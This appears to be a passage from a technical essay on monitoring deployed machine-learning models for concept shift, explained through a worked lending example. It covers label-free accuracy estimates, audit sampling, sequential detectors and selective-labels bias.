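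When labels cause inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, the mechanism is p(x|y). The inputs come from both parts of the process:

p(x) = sum over y of p(x|y) · p(y).

A change in p(x|y) therefore usually changes p(x) too. Suppose high blood pressure is only a symptom of kidney disease. If a new drug lowers the frequency of high blood pressure among diseased patients from 90% to 70%, the frequency among all patients falls from 60% to 50%, which an input test can detect.

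The test does not show what caused the fall. If the share of diseased patients had dropped from a half to a third instead, the share of all patients with high blood pressure would also have fallen to 50%, but the model's accuracy would be about 77% rather than 70%. Changes in the mechanism can also cancel each other out. If 80% of diseased and 40% of healthy patients had high blood pressure, the overall figure would still be 60%, but accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 70%.

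Stronger assumptions can make it possible to distinguish between explanations for a change in the inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch a case in which the input is a function of the label plus independent, normally distributed noise. If there are two well-separated classes, a graph of the input distribution has two humps. A change in class frequencies alters their relative heights, while a change in the noise alters their widths.

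Schölkopf and colleagues' evidence comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled cases can improve the model only if p(x) contains information about p(y|x), which the causal argument predicts when labels cause inputs but not when inputs cause labels. They sorted datasets from earlier experiments by causal direction and compared the results. In regression tasks, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where the target was a cause of some inputs (p = 0.016). It usually helped little on the nine datasets where the inputs were causes (p = 0.65). In classification, unlabelled data did not significantly help on three causal datasets but did help on several others.

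This supports the argument only indirectly. The experiments used few datasets and involved no shift, and the researchers judged the causal directions themselves. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for language tasks. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) says only that p(x) *may* share information with p(y|x) when labels cause inputs, though in some cases it provably does.

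Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, point out that causal structure can also justify assuming covariate shift or label shift. Where it justifies neither, they advise assuming that a shift affects the relation between inputs and labels. This is the case in many applications. For example, high blood pressure can be both a cause and an effect of kidney disease, and a recession can affect both who applies for a loan and who repays it. Schölkopf and colleagues exclude hidden common causes, such as the recession, from their basic argument. New unlabelled data cannot identify the causal direction, because without further assumptions even labelled data on two variables are compatible with both directions.

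### Agreement between independent classifiers

Another approach estimates accuracy on the target without using source labels at all, so it doesn't matter whether p(y|x) is still the same. It needs three classifiers whose errors are independent once the true label is known. Suppose there are two classes, and each classifier is equally accurate on both. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

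agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. This can be rewritten as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two values that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the third gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

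so a₁ = 90%. The same method gives 80% and 70% for the other two. If the agreement rates later change to 62%, 58% and 62%, classifier 1 has fallen to 70% and the others have stayed the same.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends this idea to any number of classes and to losses that depend on the model's confidence. The method splits the input features into three groups, or views, that are independent given the label. The model can be a neural network as long as it sums a separate contribution from each view. Averages of products of these contributions give enough equations to solve for the class frequencies and the model's typical output for each class. The method needs more unlabelled cases if a class is rare or the views barely distinguish the classes, but the number needed does not depend on the number of input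 features.

The method cannot determine which class is which. In the example above, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. Steinhardt and Liang choose the assignment of classes that gives the lowest loss. This choice is correct if the model still matches the true classes better than it matches any reordering of them. Swapping the definitions of the two classes would not change the estimate.

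The method also misses other pure concept shifts, because agreement depends only on the inputs. If three informative views are independent given the label, the distribution of inputs determines p(y|x) up to a swap of classes. Any pure concept shift other than a swap must therefore violate this assumption before or after the change. In the lender's group B, for example, the inputs keep their structure, but it no longer corresponds to who repays.

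Independence is hard to satisfy because models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same difficult cases. If three classifiers are each 80% accurate and independent, each pair agrees 68% of the time. If shared errors raise agreement to 90%, a calculation that assumes independence gives an accuracy of about 95%. The views can also depend on each other because a class has subtypes, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. Steinhardt and Liang's method can allow for subtypes if the views are independent within each one and the model's outputs contain enough information to separate them.

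Some combinations of agreement rates would refute the assumption. For example, rates of 90%, 90% and 80% would require (2a₁ − 1)² to be 1.07, which is impossible. A fourth classifier allows more checks because it gives six agreement rates for only four unknown accuracies. These checks can still miss errors that all the classifiers share.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits they had altered to satisfy the assumption. Each picture combined pixels from three randomly chosen pictures of the same digit. They trained a model on 10,000 of these pictures and changed the brightness of the test pictures by varying amounts. The estimates followed the model's true loss closely. This confirms that the calculation works on a very different target distribution, but it doesn't show that real data often contain three independent views.

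### Carrying labels forward through gradual change

If the data change slowly, a team can try to follow them from one batch to the next. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, do this with optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of moving one set of points onto another. Their method, IUPM, works as follows:

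1. Start with a labelled batch.
2. Match each case in the next, unlabelled batch to nearby cases in the previous one, so that the total distance is as small as possible.
3. Follow the matches back through all the batches to the labelled cases. If these have different labels, give the new case a probability for each label.
4. Estimate accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with the carried labels.

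Suppose two classes sit on opposite sides of a circle and rotate by 2° between batches. After 90 steps, the classes have swapped places. Every label is reversed, but the inputs have the same distribution as at the start, so comparing only the first and last batches would not reveal the shift. IUPM can track the classes because it also uses the batches in between. This is consistent with the limit on label-free tests, which applies when the whole sequence of inputs has the same distribution as it would without a shift.

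The table shows the mean error of the accuracy estimate in percentage points. Direct matching connects each batch to the labelled one in a single step. The first two rows are for a small neural network on artificial two-dimensional data.

| Test | Average Confidence | ATC | Direct matching | IUPM | IUPM with some new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating half-moons | 35.3 | 36.8 | 23.2 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
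| Rotating clusters | 44.0 | 43.5 | 46.7 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| Rotating handwritten digits | 49.3 | 48.4 | 21.9 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Altered photographs, seven types | 9.5 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

IUPM did best in each row even without new labels, but it was still wrong by 30 points on the rotating clusters. Its lead over ATC on the photographs was small, and ATC was clearly better on rotated photographs, where it was wrong by 5.6 points and IUPM by 10.2.

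Koebler and colleagues also tested a real change over time. They trained a model to classify US yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 as male or female, took labels from 1935, and followed the model until 2013. Accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. They suggest that hairstyles were one reason, since many male students around 1980 wore their hair much as female students had around 1930. Only IUPM's estimate showed the drop, and IUPM needed new labels to follow the recovery.

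IUPM requests labels when the carried ones become too uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of each case's estimated error, which is zero if the carried labels all agree and 0.46 if they are split 70/30. When the average over a batch exceeds 0.1, IUPM requests labels for the cases with the highest values. In the artificial tests, each request covered half a batch. On the half-moons, IUPM made 10 requests over 100 steps, while choosing cases at random took about 23 requests and gave similar errors.

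An abrupt change can make the estimate wrong without triggering a request for labels. If the two classes on the circle swap places between one batch and the next, the match that requires the least movement leaves every point where it is. Every carried label is then wrong, but the labels matched to each case still agree, so the uncertainty stays at zero and IUPM requests no labels.

The method can also miss a slow change if the inputs don't change. Suppose group B's repayment rate falls by one point a month from 70% to 40%. If each month's applicants match last month's exactly, the carried labels still imply a rate of 70%. The theorem behind IUPM excludes this case. It assumes that the chance of a label differs between consecutive batches by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, so for identical inputs it cannot change. Under this condition, the estimation error is at most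 the sum over all steps of that constant times the average distance moved, so it can grow with every batch.

Unlabelled data can reveal a large jump in the inputs, a sign that the change is no longer gradual, but unlabelled data cannot show how quickly labels change with distance. Koebler and colleagues used labels from consecutive batches to estimate this rate for the yearbook portraits.

### Predicting the size of a concept shift from the inputs

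A weaker assumption is that p(x) and p(y|x) tend to change by similar amounts. The size of the input shift then indicates how far off an estimate might be, but not in which direction. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined this assumption using two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. They analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Most of these studies estimated how much a treatment changed people's answers.

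For every pair of sites, they measured, in standard deviations, how much the average participant differed in characteristics such as age, gender and education. They then measured the difference in results that these characteristics did not explain, relative to its own standard deviation. This unexplained difference was usually smaller than the difference in characteristics. Adjusting only for participants' characteristics, which would be enough if the covariate-shift assumption held, gave 95% prediction intervals that contained the new site's result less than 95% of the time. Widening the intervals in proportion to the input shift brought coverage to 95% in most cases, and the intervals were still much narrower than worst-case intervals.

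The same calculation works for accuracy. When the lender's mix moves from 70/30 to 40/60, group B's share changes by 30 points, or 0.65 standard deviations. Within the groups, the correctness of a prediction has a standard deviation of 31 points. The margin around the covariate-shift estimate of 80% is therefore 0.65 × 31 = 20 points, so the range is 60% to 100%. If group B's repayment rate has also fallen to 40%, true accuracy is 62%, just inside the range. But if the repayment rate falls and the mix stays at 70/30, the margin is zero and the lender's estimate is 87.5%, while true accuracy is 78.5%.

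Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent disturbances change how common different kinds of people are. These disturbances affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree. Under this model, the unexplained shift tends to be smaller than the input shift, but this is not guaranteed. With many uncorrelated characteristics, the model implies only that the bound holds at least 68% of the time. The higher coverage is an empirical result from these experiments, whose organisers tried to keep conditions the same everywhere.

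Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to similar settings and exclude adversarial changes and changes in recruitment. A fraudster who imitates legitimate payments deliberately keeps the input shift small. By contrast, an advertising campaign can greatly change the mix of applicants without affecting repayment within each group. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tries to separate such a systematic change from the random disturbances that follow it, so that reweighting corrects only the systematic part.

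A team can check part of the random-shift model without labels. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) derives that differences between source and target should follow a normal distribution that is wider than sampling error alone would produce. If one input has moved far more than all the others, the differences probably don't follow this distribution. Even if the inputs fit it, p(y|x) may have changed much more than they did.

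### Learning from earlier labelled shifts

An organisation with records of past shifts can try to learn which changes in the inputs mattered. Tan and colleagues train a small classifier on the results of earlier checks that used labels. It takes the p-values or test statistics of four label-free tests as inputs and predicts whether drift has occurred.

In their simulations, the training records covered 50 checks without drift and 120 in which the mean, variance or correlation of the inputs changed. The best version was right in 71.4% of new checks, compared with 57.5% for the best single test. However, only one in 13 of the new checks had no drift, so an alarm that always sounded would have been right 92% of the time. The best version also had a false-alarm rate of 9%, compared with 4% for the single test. A version with a 5% false-alarm rate was right in 67.8% of checks, still more than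 the single test.

The verdicts in these simulations recorded changes in p(x), so the simulations do not test whether the approach can detect concept shift. To detect it, a lender would need verdicts that record whether accuracy fell or repayment rates within groups changed. The classifier could then learn, for example, that a certain seasonal change in applicants usually comes with more defaults. This works only if new shifts resemble old ones, and the lender would need new labels to tell when they no longer do.

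### Using a second model as a judge

A language model can read a case and supply a label in place of a human expert. The team then treats the share of cases on which the monitored model agrees with this judge as a measure of accuracy. Even a good judge makes the figure hard to interpret. If there are two classes, the model is right 80% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on

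0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases. A team that knows the judge's accuracy can correct for this: (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 80%. But if the judge's accuracy has fallen to 80% on the new data without anyone noticing, agreement drops to 68%, and the same correction gives 72.5% although the model has not become worse. If the two models share errors, the estimate can be too high instead. In the image tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, estimates that took CLIP's predictions as the true labels were off by about 10 points on average.

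A judge can reveal a pure concept shift only if it has up-to-date information about how the inputs relate to the label. A language model that reads loan applications without information about the closure of group B's employer will keep predicting that group B will repay. Its labels depend on the applications and what it learned earlier, so their distribution is the same before and after the closure. Giving it information about the closure could change its labels, but that information would come from outside the applications, and the model would still have to estimate how far repayment had fallen.

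Concept shift is easier to detect without ground-truth labels when the label is a judgement about something the judge can see, rather than an outcome that has not happened yet. For example, if a website changes its definition of a toxic comment, a language model can apply the new written policy to recent comments.

Early outcomes can be better substitutes for labels than a second model's predictions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists both kinds of substitute, including billing codes, laboratory results, 30-day readmissions in place of 90-day ones, and labels from auxiliary models. A readmission within 30 days is new information about the patient, so it can reveal a change in p(y|x) even if patients' recorded inputs look the same as before. The lender could use missed first payments in the same way. Their usefulness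 depends on how reliably they predict eventual default, and that relation can change too, for instance if borrowers who miss one payment become more likely to catch up.

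## Using a small number of labels to detect concept shift

Confidence-based estimates do not change under pure concept shift because the scores depend only on the inputs. Labels for current cases do reflect the shift, and a small number is often enough to detect it. The simplest way to get them is an audit sample, a random sample of target cases for which someone finds the correct answer. A hospital can get these labels within days by asking radiologists to read 100 recent scans, but a lender has to wait until its borrowers repay or default.

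### The audit-gap test

As before, C is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the confidence score. The mean audit gap over n audited cases is

gap = (1/n) × sum over audited cases of (C − S).

If the scores are calibrated on the target, the expected gap is zero. In the loan example, this holds for any mix of groups A and B, as long as each group repays at its old rate. An advertising campaign that lowers accuracy to 80% leaves the expected gap at zero, because the scores already reflect the drop. If group B's repayment rate falls to 40%, the expected gap is −9 points.

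A single audit can also show a gap by chance. With calibrated scores, C − S has a standard deviation of about 31 points in the loan example, so the mean of 100 cases has a standard error of 3.1 points. A one-sided 5% test therefore raises an alarm when the gap is below −5.1 points.

Many models are already miscalibrated at launch. The classifier with 80% accuracy and a mean score of 0.86 had a gap of −6 points on source data, so a later audit gap of −8 points would mean a change of only −2. The team should test this change in the gap, not the gap itself. The test also has to allow for sampling error in the launch gap. This error matters little if the launch gap was measured on 10,000 labelled cases, but it doubles the variance of the estimated change if the launch sample was only as large as the audit.

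Subtracting the launch gap is not always enough, because the gap can change with the mix of inputs. Suppose the gap is zero in group A and −20 points in group B, where the model is overconfident. If the mix of A and B shifts from 70/30 to 40/60, the overall gap goes from −6 to −12 points, although nothing has changed within either group. The team can correct for this by reweighting the source cases to match the current mix, as PAPE does, before computing the launch gap. If a gap remains after this correction, either p(y|x) has changed or the model is now scoring kinds of input that the source did not contain.

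The mean gap can also miss a concept shift whose effects on the two groups cancel. Computing the gap separately for each range of scores would reveal the shift, but each range would then need enough labels of its own.

A persistent gap does not always require a new model. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) discusses a model that still ranks applicants well but whose probabilities no longer match the default rate, for reasons that are unclear from the data. It recommends trying recalibration and collecting targeted labels before considering retraining. Recalibration would be enough for the lender here, because changing group B's repayment score from 0.70 to 0.40 would correct the accuracy estimate and change the prediction to "defaults".

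### How many labels the test needs

Suppose the lender wants a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If it simply compares the share of correct predictions with the old accuracy, the number of labels it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / Δ]²,

where Δ is the fall in accuracy, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of C before and after it. For a fall from 87.5% to 78.5%, σ₀ is 0.331, σ₁ is 0.411 and Δ is 0.09, so the lender needs about 98 labels. The same formula works for the audit gap with the standard deviations of C − S, which are smaller because the scores explain part of the variation in C.

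| Change | Applicants sampled | Labels needed, share correct | Labels needed, audit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by 9 points | All | 98 | 81 |
| Accuracy falls by 2 points | All | about 1,770 | about 1,530 |
| Group B's repayment falls from 70% to 40% | Group B only | 16 | 16 |

Small falls in accuracy take many labels to detect, because the number needed grows roughly with the square of 1/Δ, where Δ is the size of the fall. A team should therefore decide in advance how large a fall would make it act, since labels used to look for smaller ones are wasted.

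Sampling only group B reduces the number of labels needed to 16, or 17 by an exact calculation, because the 30-point fall is no longer averaged with the 70% of applicants whose behaviour has not changed. But the lender has to know which group to sample, since 16 labels from group A would not detect the fall. If the lender tested both groups and kept the total false-alarm rate at 5%, it would need about 20 labels from each. With 20 groups like B, it would need about 33 from each, or 660 in total, far more than a random audit of all applicants needs to detect a 9-point fall.

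### Correcting the accuracy estimate

The audit can also repair the estimate. The lender adds the mean audit gap to the mean confidence score of all current applicants:

corrected estimate = 87.5 − 9 = 78.5%.

This is a case of prediction-powered inference, a general method that combines many cheap predictions with a few true labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of such an estimate as

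σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n,

where N is the number of unlabelled cases, n the number of labelled ones, σ_f the standard deviation of the predictions and σ_ε that of the prediction errors. Here the "prediction" is the confidence score and the quantity it predicts is C. With thousands of unlabelled applicants the first term is negligible. With 200 labels, the 95% margin is about ±4.9 points, compared with ±5.7 points for the share of correct predictions in the audit alone.

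The audit measures the scores' average error, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are, provided the audited cases are a random sample of the same applicants whose scores are averaged. Bad scores do make the estimate less precise, and very bad ones can make it less precise than the audit alone. To prevent this, the team can multiply the scores by a weight λ, both in the overall average and in the correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no larger than that of an estimate from the labels alone. For the lender after the shift, the best λ is 2.2, because repayment now differs by 55 points between the groups, while the scores differ by only 25. This reduces the margin to ±4.5 points.

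Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the team needs about R² × 100% fewer labels if the predictions explain a fraction R² of the variation in the outcome. Confidence scores often explain little of it. For example, the lender's scores explain only 12% of the variation in C before the shift, so they save about 12% of the labels. If the model gave every applicant a score of 0.875, the scores would explain none of the variation and save no labels.

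A second model can further reduce the number of human labels needed. In the earlier example, a language model judge that was right 90% of the time checked a classifier that was right 80% of the time. The judge's verdicts would explain 53% of the variation in C, so about half as many human labels would be enough. If the judge's accuracy fell to 80% without anyone noticing, the reduction in labels would be only 26%, but the estimate would remain unbiased. Without human labels, the same unnoticed fall made the estimate 7.5 points too low.

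*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) adapts the method to evaluations with very few labels per question by using labels from related tasks to recalibrate the predictions for each task. It reports substantially narrower confidence intervals when labels are scarce. A company that monitors one model in 50 hospitals has a similar problem, since each hospital may be able to label only a handful of cases.

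### Which cases to label, and when

The lender can improve on a random sample by labelling more of the cases whose outcomes are hard to predict. If it labels 100 applicants from each group and weights the results by the groups' true shares, 70% and 30%, the margin of error falls to ±4.2 points, still using 200 labels. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of choice. Its method decides which of several predictors to use for each case, given their prices, and samples true labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty.

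Unequal sampling is safe only if every kind of case has some chance of selection and the weights undo the imbalance. *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes labelling the most uncertain cases first. Its method groups labelled cases by confidence score, uses each group's accuracy to predict accuracy on new data, and prefers cases from groups where correct and wrong predictions are most mixed. The paper reports needing 80% to 100% fewer labels to reach the same error. A 100% reduction means the method needed no new labels, which is impossible in general under pure concept shift. The method's correction assumes covariate shift, and the paper's tests simulate shift by changing the proportions of different kinds of case. A lender that labelled the most uncertain cases first would mostly check group B and could miss a fall in group A's repayment.

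The timing of labels raises a similar problem. If the lender tries to save labels by requesting them only after an alarm on the inputs, it might wait for years, because pure concept shift doesn't make that alarm more frequent. *MLDemon* (2021) requests labels at regular intervals and waits longer only if the signal from unlabelled data has tracked accuracy so far. It combines labelled and unlabelled data in a running estimate and works within a labelling budget. Even a signal with a good record can stop tracking accuracy when the concept shifts, so the interval needs an upper limit. Koebler and colleagues' method, which requests labels based on disagreement among carried labels, would need a similar limit.

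With a fixed schedule, the lender can calculate its risk. An audit of 98 labels every quarter uses 392 labels a year. It has an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point fall at the first audit afterwards and a 96% chance of detecting it by the second.

### When labels arrive late

Some labels are free but arrive late. A team can store the accuracy estimate for each month's cases and compare it with the actual accuracy once the labels arrive. If the lender grants 1,000 loans in January after group B's employer has closed, it will find a year later that accuracy was about 78.5% rather than the estimated 87.5%. The standard error is 1.3 points, so a 9-point gap will make the shift obvious.

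By then the lender will have granted about 12,000 loans under the new conditions, 3,600 of them to group B. If group B defaults at a rate of 60% instead of 30%, that means 1,080 additional defaults. The lender may also have retrained its model on labels from before the closure, which would fit it to the old relation again.

A measured gap is already out of date when the lender gets it. If the lender adds January's gap of −9 points to this month's mean confidence, the corrected estimate will be off by however much the gap has changed since January. For example, if group B has found new jobs and repays at 70% again, the correction changes the estimate from 87.5%, which is correct, to 78.5%. Old gaps can show that the scores have been unreliable, but the lender needs current labels to measure how unreliable they are now.

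The lender can shorten the wait by comparing batches of loans at the same age. Suppose a fifth of group B's eventual defaults normally happen within three months. The three-month default rate is then 6% before the closure and 12% after it. Detecting this difference takes about 120 group B loans instead of 16, but the lender makes 300 such loans a month, so it can still detect the shift nine months earlier.

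This depends on the timing of defaults staying stable. If two-fifths of defaults began to happen within three months while the total stayed at 30%, the three-month rate would also rise to 12%. Solozobov lists this risk in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, along with the risk that early labels are unrepresentative.

The same work describes seven kinds of proxy evidence for the period before labels arrive:

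- shifts in the model's scores
- shifts in the input features
- changes in the model's uncertainty
- disagreement between models
- operational signals, such as complaints and manual reviews
- outcomes that mature early
- approximate labels from other sources, such as fraud alerts from card networks

Solozobov tested the first three on about 590,000 online card transactions, divided into a reference month and five later ones. The proxies flagged all five months when the inputs changed, whether or not the labels also changed. They flagged none when Solozobov relabelled frauds as legitimate and left the inputs unchanged, even though the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the last month.

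The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a month counted as flagged if its proxy score differed enough from the score of the same month without the artificial change, and a real monitoring team has no unchanged copy to compare against. The four kinds of evidence that Solozobov did not test include the most promising ones for concept shift, namely complaints, early outcomes and outside alerts, which can contain new information about the labels. Solozobov also rates disagreement between models as moderately useful for detecting a change in p(y|x), but for pure concept shift this is true only if at least one of the models is retrained on new labels.

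Solozobov concludes that teams have to check the ground truth periodically, at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence they can tolerate.

### Detectors for a stream of labels

If labels keep arriving, the team can test them continuously, but it needs a sequential test to keep false alarms under control.

Many detectors designed for data streams track the model's errors as labels arrive. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) reviews 15 detectors, most of which work this way. One example, EDDM, measures the number of cases between successive errors. For the lender, the average is 8 applicants before the closure and fewer than 5 afterwards. Khan and Sadaoui warn that such detectors need labelled data and can react to noise. The detectors also respond to any loss of accuracy, including one caused by a new mix of applicants.

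*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a few true labels per round. A second model labels the remaining cases, and the method uses the true labels to correct that model's average error. It then calculates a lower confidence bound on the average loss (for example, the error rate) since deployment. It raises an alarm if this bound exceeds an upper bound on the loss at launch plus a chosen tolerance. If the true labels come from a random sample in each round, the total false-alarm rate stays below a set level, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how poor the second model is.

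Averaging over the whole period since deployment delays the alarm when a change comes late. Suppose accuracy falls by 9 points after a year of normal operation and the tolerance is 3 points. The average loss exceeds the tolerance only after another six months, so an alarm would not be justified sooner, even with unlimited labels.

#### Conformal martingales

Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, offers a way to find out what kind of change has occurred. The method works like a series of bets:

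1. Give each new labelled case a score for how typical it is of its class. For handwritten digits, Vovk divides the distance to the nearest example of any other digit by the distance to the nearest example of the same digit.
2. Rank this score among those of all cases so far with the same label, and convert the rank into a number between 0 and 1.
3. Bet against the assumption that these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The odds are fair if nothing has changed.
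4. Treat the accumulated winnings as evidence of a shift.

If nothing has changed, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, so raising an alarm at 100 units gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The gambler's running total is called a conformal martingale.

Step 2 compares each case only with others of its own class, so a change in class frequencies does not affect the result. A separate martingale, which gives every case of a class the same score, detects changes in class frequencies. Multiplying the two martingales gives valid evidence against the assumption that nothing has changed, and this evidence divides exactly into one part for changes in class frequencies and one for changes within classes.

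Vovk tried this on 9,298 handwritten digits from the USPS collection. An earlier martingale that did not separate changes within classes from changes in class frequencies had reached more than 10¹⁸. The part for changes within classes reached about 10¹⁰, growing mostly on the 2,007 images that had originally formed the test set. The part for changes in class frequencies exceeded the earlier martingale's total. The split depends on how the method measures typicality, and other measures often gave quite different results. Vovk also chose the betting settings partly because they worked on these digits.

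The terminology needs care, because Vovk defines concept shift as a change in p(x|y) and not in p(y|x). In the loan example the two definitions lead to different alarms:

| Situation | Mean audit gap | Inputs within each class, p(x\|y) | Class frequencies, p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: mix 40/60 | 0 | change | change |
| Pure concept shift: B repays 40% | −9 points | change | change |
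| Label shift: default rate doubles | −11 points | same | change |

Vovk's two parts can distinguish label shift from covariate shift and pure concept shift, but cannot distinguish those two from each other. Under covariate shift, for example, group B's share of the applicants who repay rises from 24% to 52.5%, so p(x|y) changes even though each group repays at the same rate as before. The audit gap separates covariate shift from the other two, but not label shift from pure concept shift. A lender that calculates both parts and the audit gap can tell the three cases apart, as long as its model was calibrated at launch.

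#### CDSeer

Vovk's experiment used the label of every digit. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, present CDSeer, a detector that needs labels for less than 1% of cases. They developed it with the telecommunications company Ericsson, where engineers wanted to label a few cases per session at times that suited them. CDSeer works as follows:

1. Group the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs.
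2. Ask an expert to label one case per cluster. The expert can replace it with another from the same cluster or skip it.
3. Keep the 15 newest labels and spread them to nearby unlabelled cases.
4. Train a second model, the inspector, on the result.
5. Raise an alarm when the deployed model and the inspector begin to disagree more often.

The inspector can respond to a pure concept shift because it is trained on new labels. Pham and colleagues compared CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier detector that requests labels for low-confidence cases. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of shifts detected.

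| Dataset | CDSeer: labelled | Precision | Recall | ECHO: labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router congestion | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% |
| SEA (artificial) | 0.6% | 61.5% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Sine (artificial) | 0.6% | 48.1% | 80% | 0.03% | 100% | 50% |
| Electricity prices | 0.6% | 30.4% | 72.7% | 48.7% | 10.9% | 81.8% |
| Rain | 0.6% | 15.0% | 80% | 100% | 6.5% | 100% |
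| Failed computing jobs | 0.8% | 17.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% | 1.3% | 75% |

On the router data, a month of records from Ericsson, CDSeer made 80 label requests and ECHO made 22,459. The data contain only two concept shifts, both caused by equipment upgrades, so the 100% recall is weak evidence. For the last three datasets, nobody knows when the concept shifted. Pham and colleagues used the alarms of a detector that had every label as the ground truth, so some of CDSeer's "false" alarms may have been correct.

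CDSeer assumes that cases in the same cluster usually have the same label. This is reasonable for many technical measurements but not for the lender. All members of group B look identical in the data, but some repay and others default. One label from such a cluster provides almost no evidence about whether the repayment rate is 70% or 40%, and spreading it to the rest of the cluster only repeats one borrower's outcome. One label per cluster is also not a random sample of cases, so a team estimating accuracy from these labels would have to weight them by cluster size.

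### When decisions determine which labels exist

So far the lender has granted every loan. If it refuses some applicants, it sees outcomes only for those it accepts, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* calls selective labels. In the paper's extreme example, every accepted case has a positive outcome whichever model is in use, so the labels can never reveal a mistake. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), evaluations of credit models on approved applicants systematically misstate accuracy for all applicants.

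Suppose loan officers ask group B applicants about their jobs, do not record the answer, and approve only those who have one. After the employer closes, 60 of the 300 group B applicants in each month's 1,000 still have jobs, and 80% of them repay. Together with the 700 members of group A, they give the lender 760 labels:

| | Approved applicants | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 93.0% | 87.5% |
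| True accuracy | 93.8% | 78.5% |
| Gap | +0.8 points | −9 points |

The audit gap suggests that the model is slightly underconfident. In group B, the labels imply that repayment is 10 points higher than the score predicts, but it is actually 30 points lower. More approved loans would not help, because they leave out the people whose behaviour the lender needs to see.

Selection can also produce a false alarm. If the officers had started asking about jobs before the closure, group B's observed repayment rate would have risen from 70% to 80% even though the group had not changed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes this as an apparent shift in p(y|x) caused by hidden labels.

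The lender can correct the sample by reweighting if acceptance depends only on recorded features and every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. Here acceptance depends on an unrecorded answer, so reweighting by group would not remove the error.

The same problem occurs in medicine, where it is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies it in models that use electrocardiograms to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. Patients receive a confirmed diagnosis only if doctors choose to test them, and that choice depends partly on information the model is not given.

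The lender can fix this by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. After the closure, a 5% share means 12 extra loans a month, each representing 20 refused applicants. On average, 3.6 of the 12 borrowers repay. Adding 20 × 3.6 = 72 correct predictions to the 713 among approved applicants gives 785 out of 1,000, the true accuracy. The estimate has a margin of error of about ±6 points with one month of these loans and about ±2 with a year of them.

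About eight of the 12 extra loans default each month, or roughly 100 a year. At a loss of $5,000 per default, the exceptions cost the lender about $500,000 a year, minus the interest from borrowers who repay. Making fewer exceptions would cost less but take longer to reveal a shift, and the lender would still have to wait a year for each full label. A hospital faces a harder choice, because a random exception could mean an invasive test for a patient who does not seem to need one.

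*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which offered small loans in Spain and made such exceptions by approving 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went at least three months into arrears, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved normally. The random sample therefore contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have.

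Selection in this dataset cannot explain the whole difference. The dataset also contains 18,047 refused applications, and even if all those applicants had failed to pay, the overall share of bad loans would have been only 58%. The dataset may include only some of the refusals, which would fit the acceptance rates of 20% to 40% that Kozodoi and colleagues mention.

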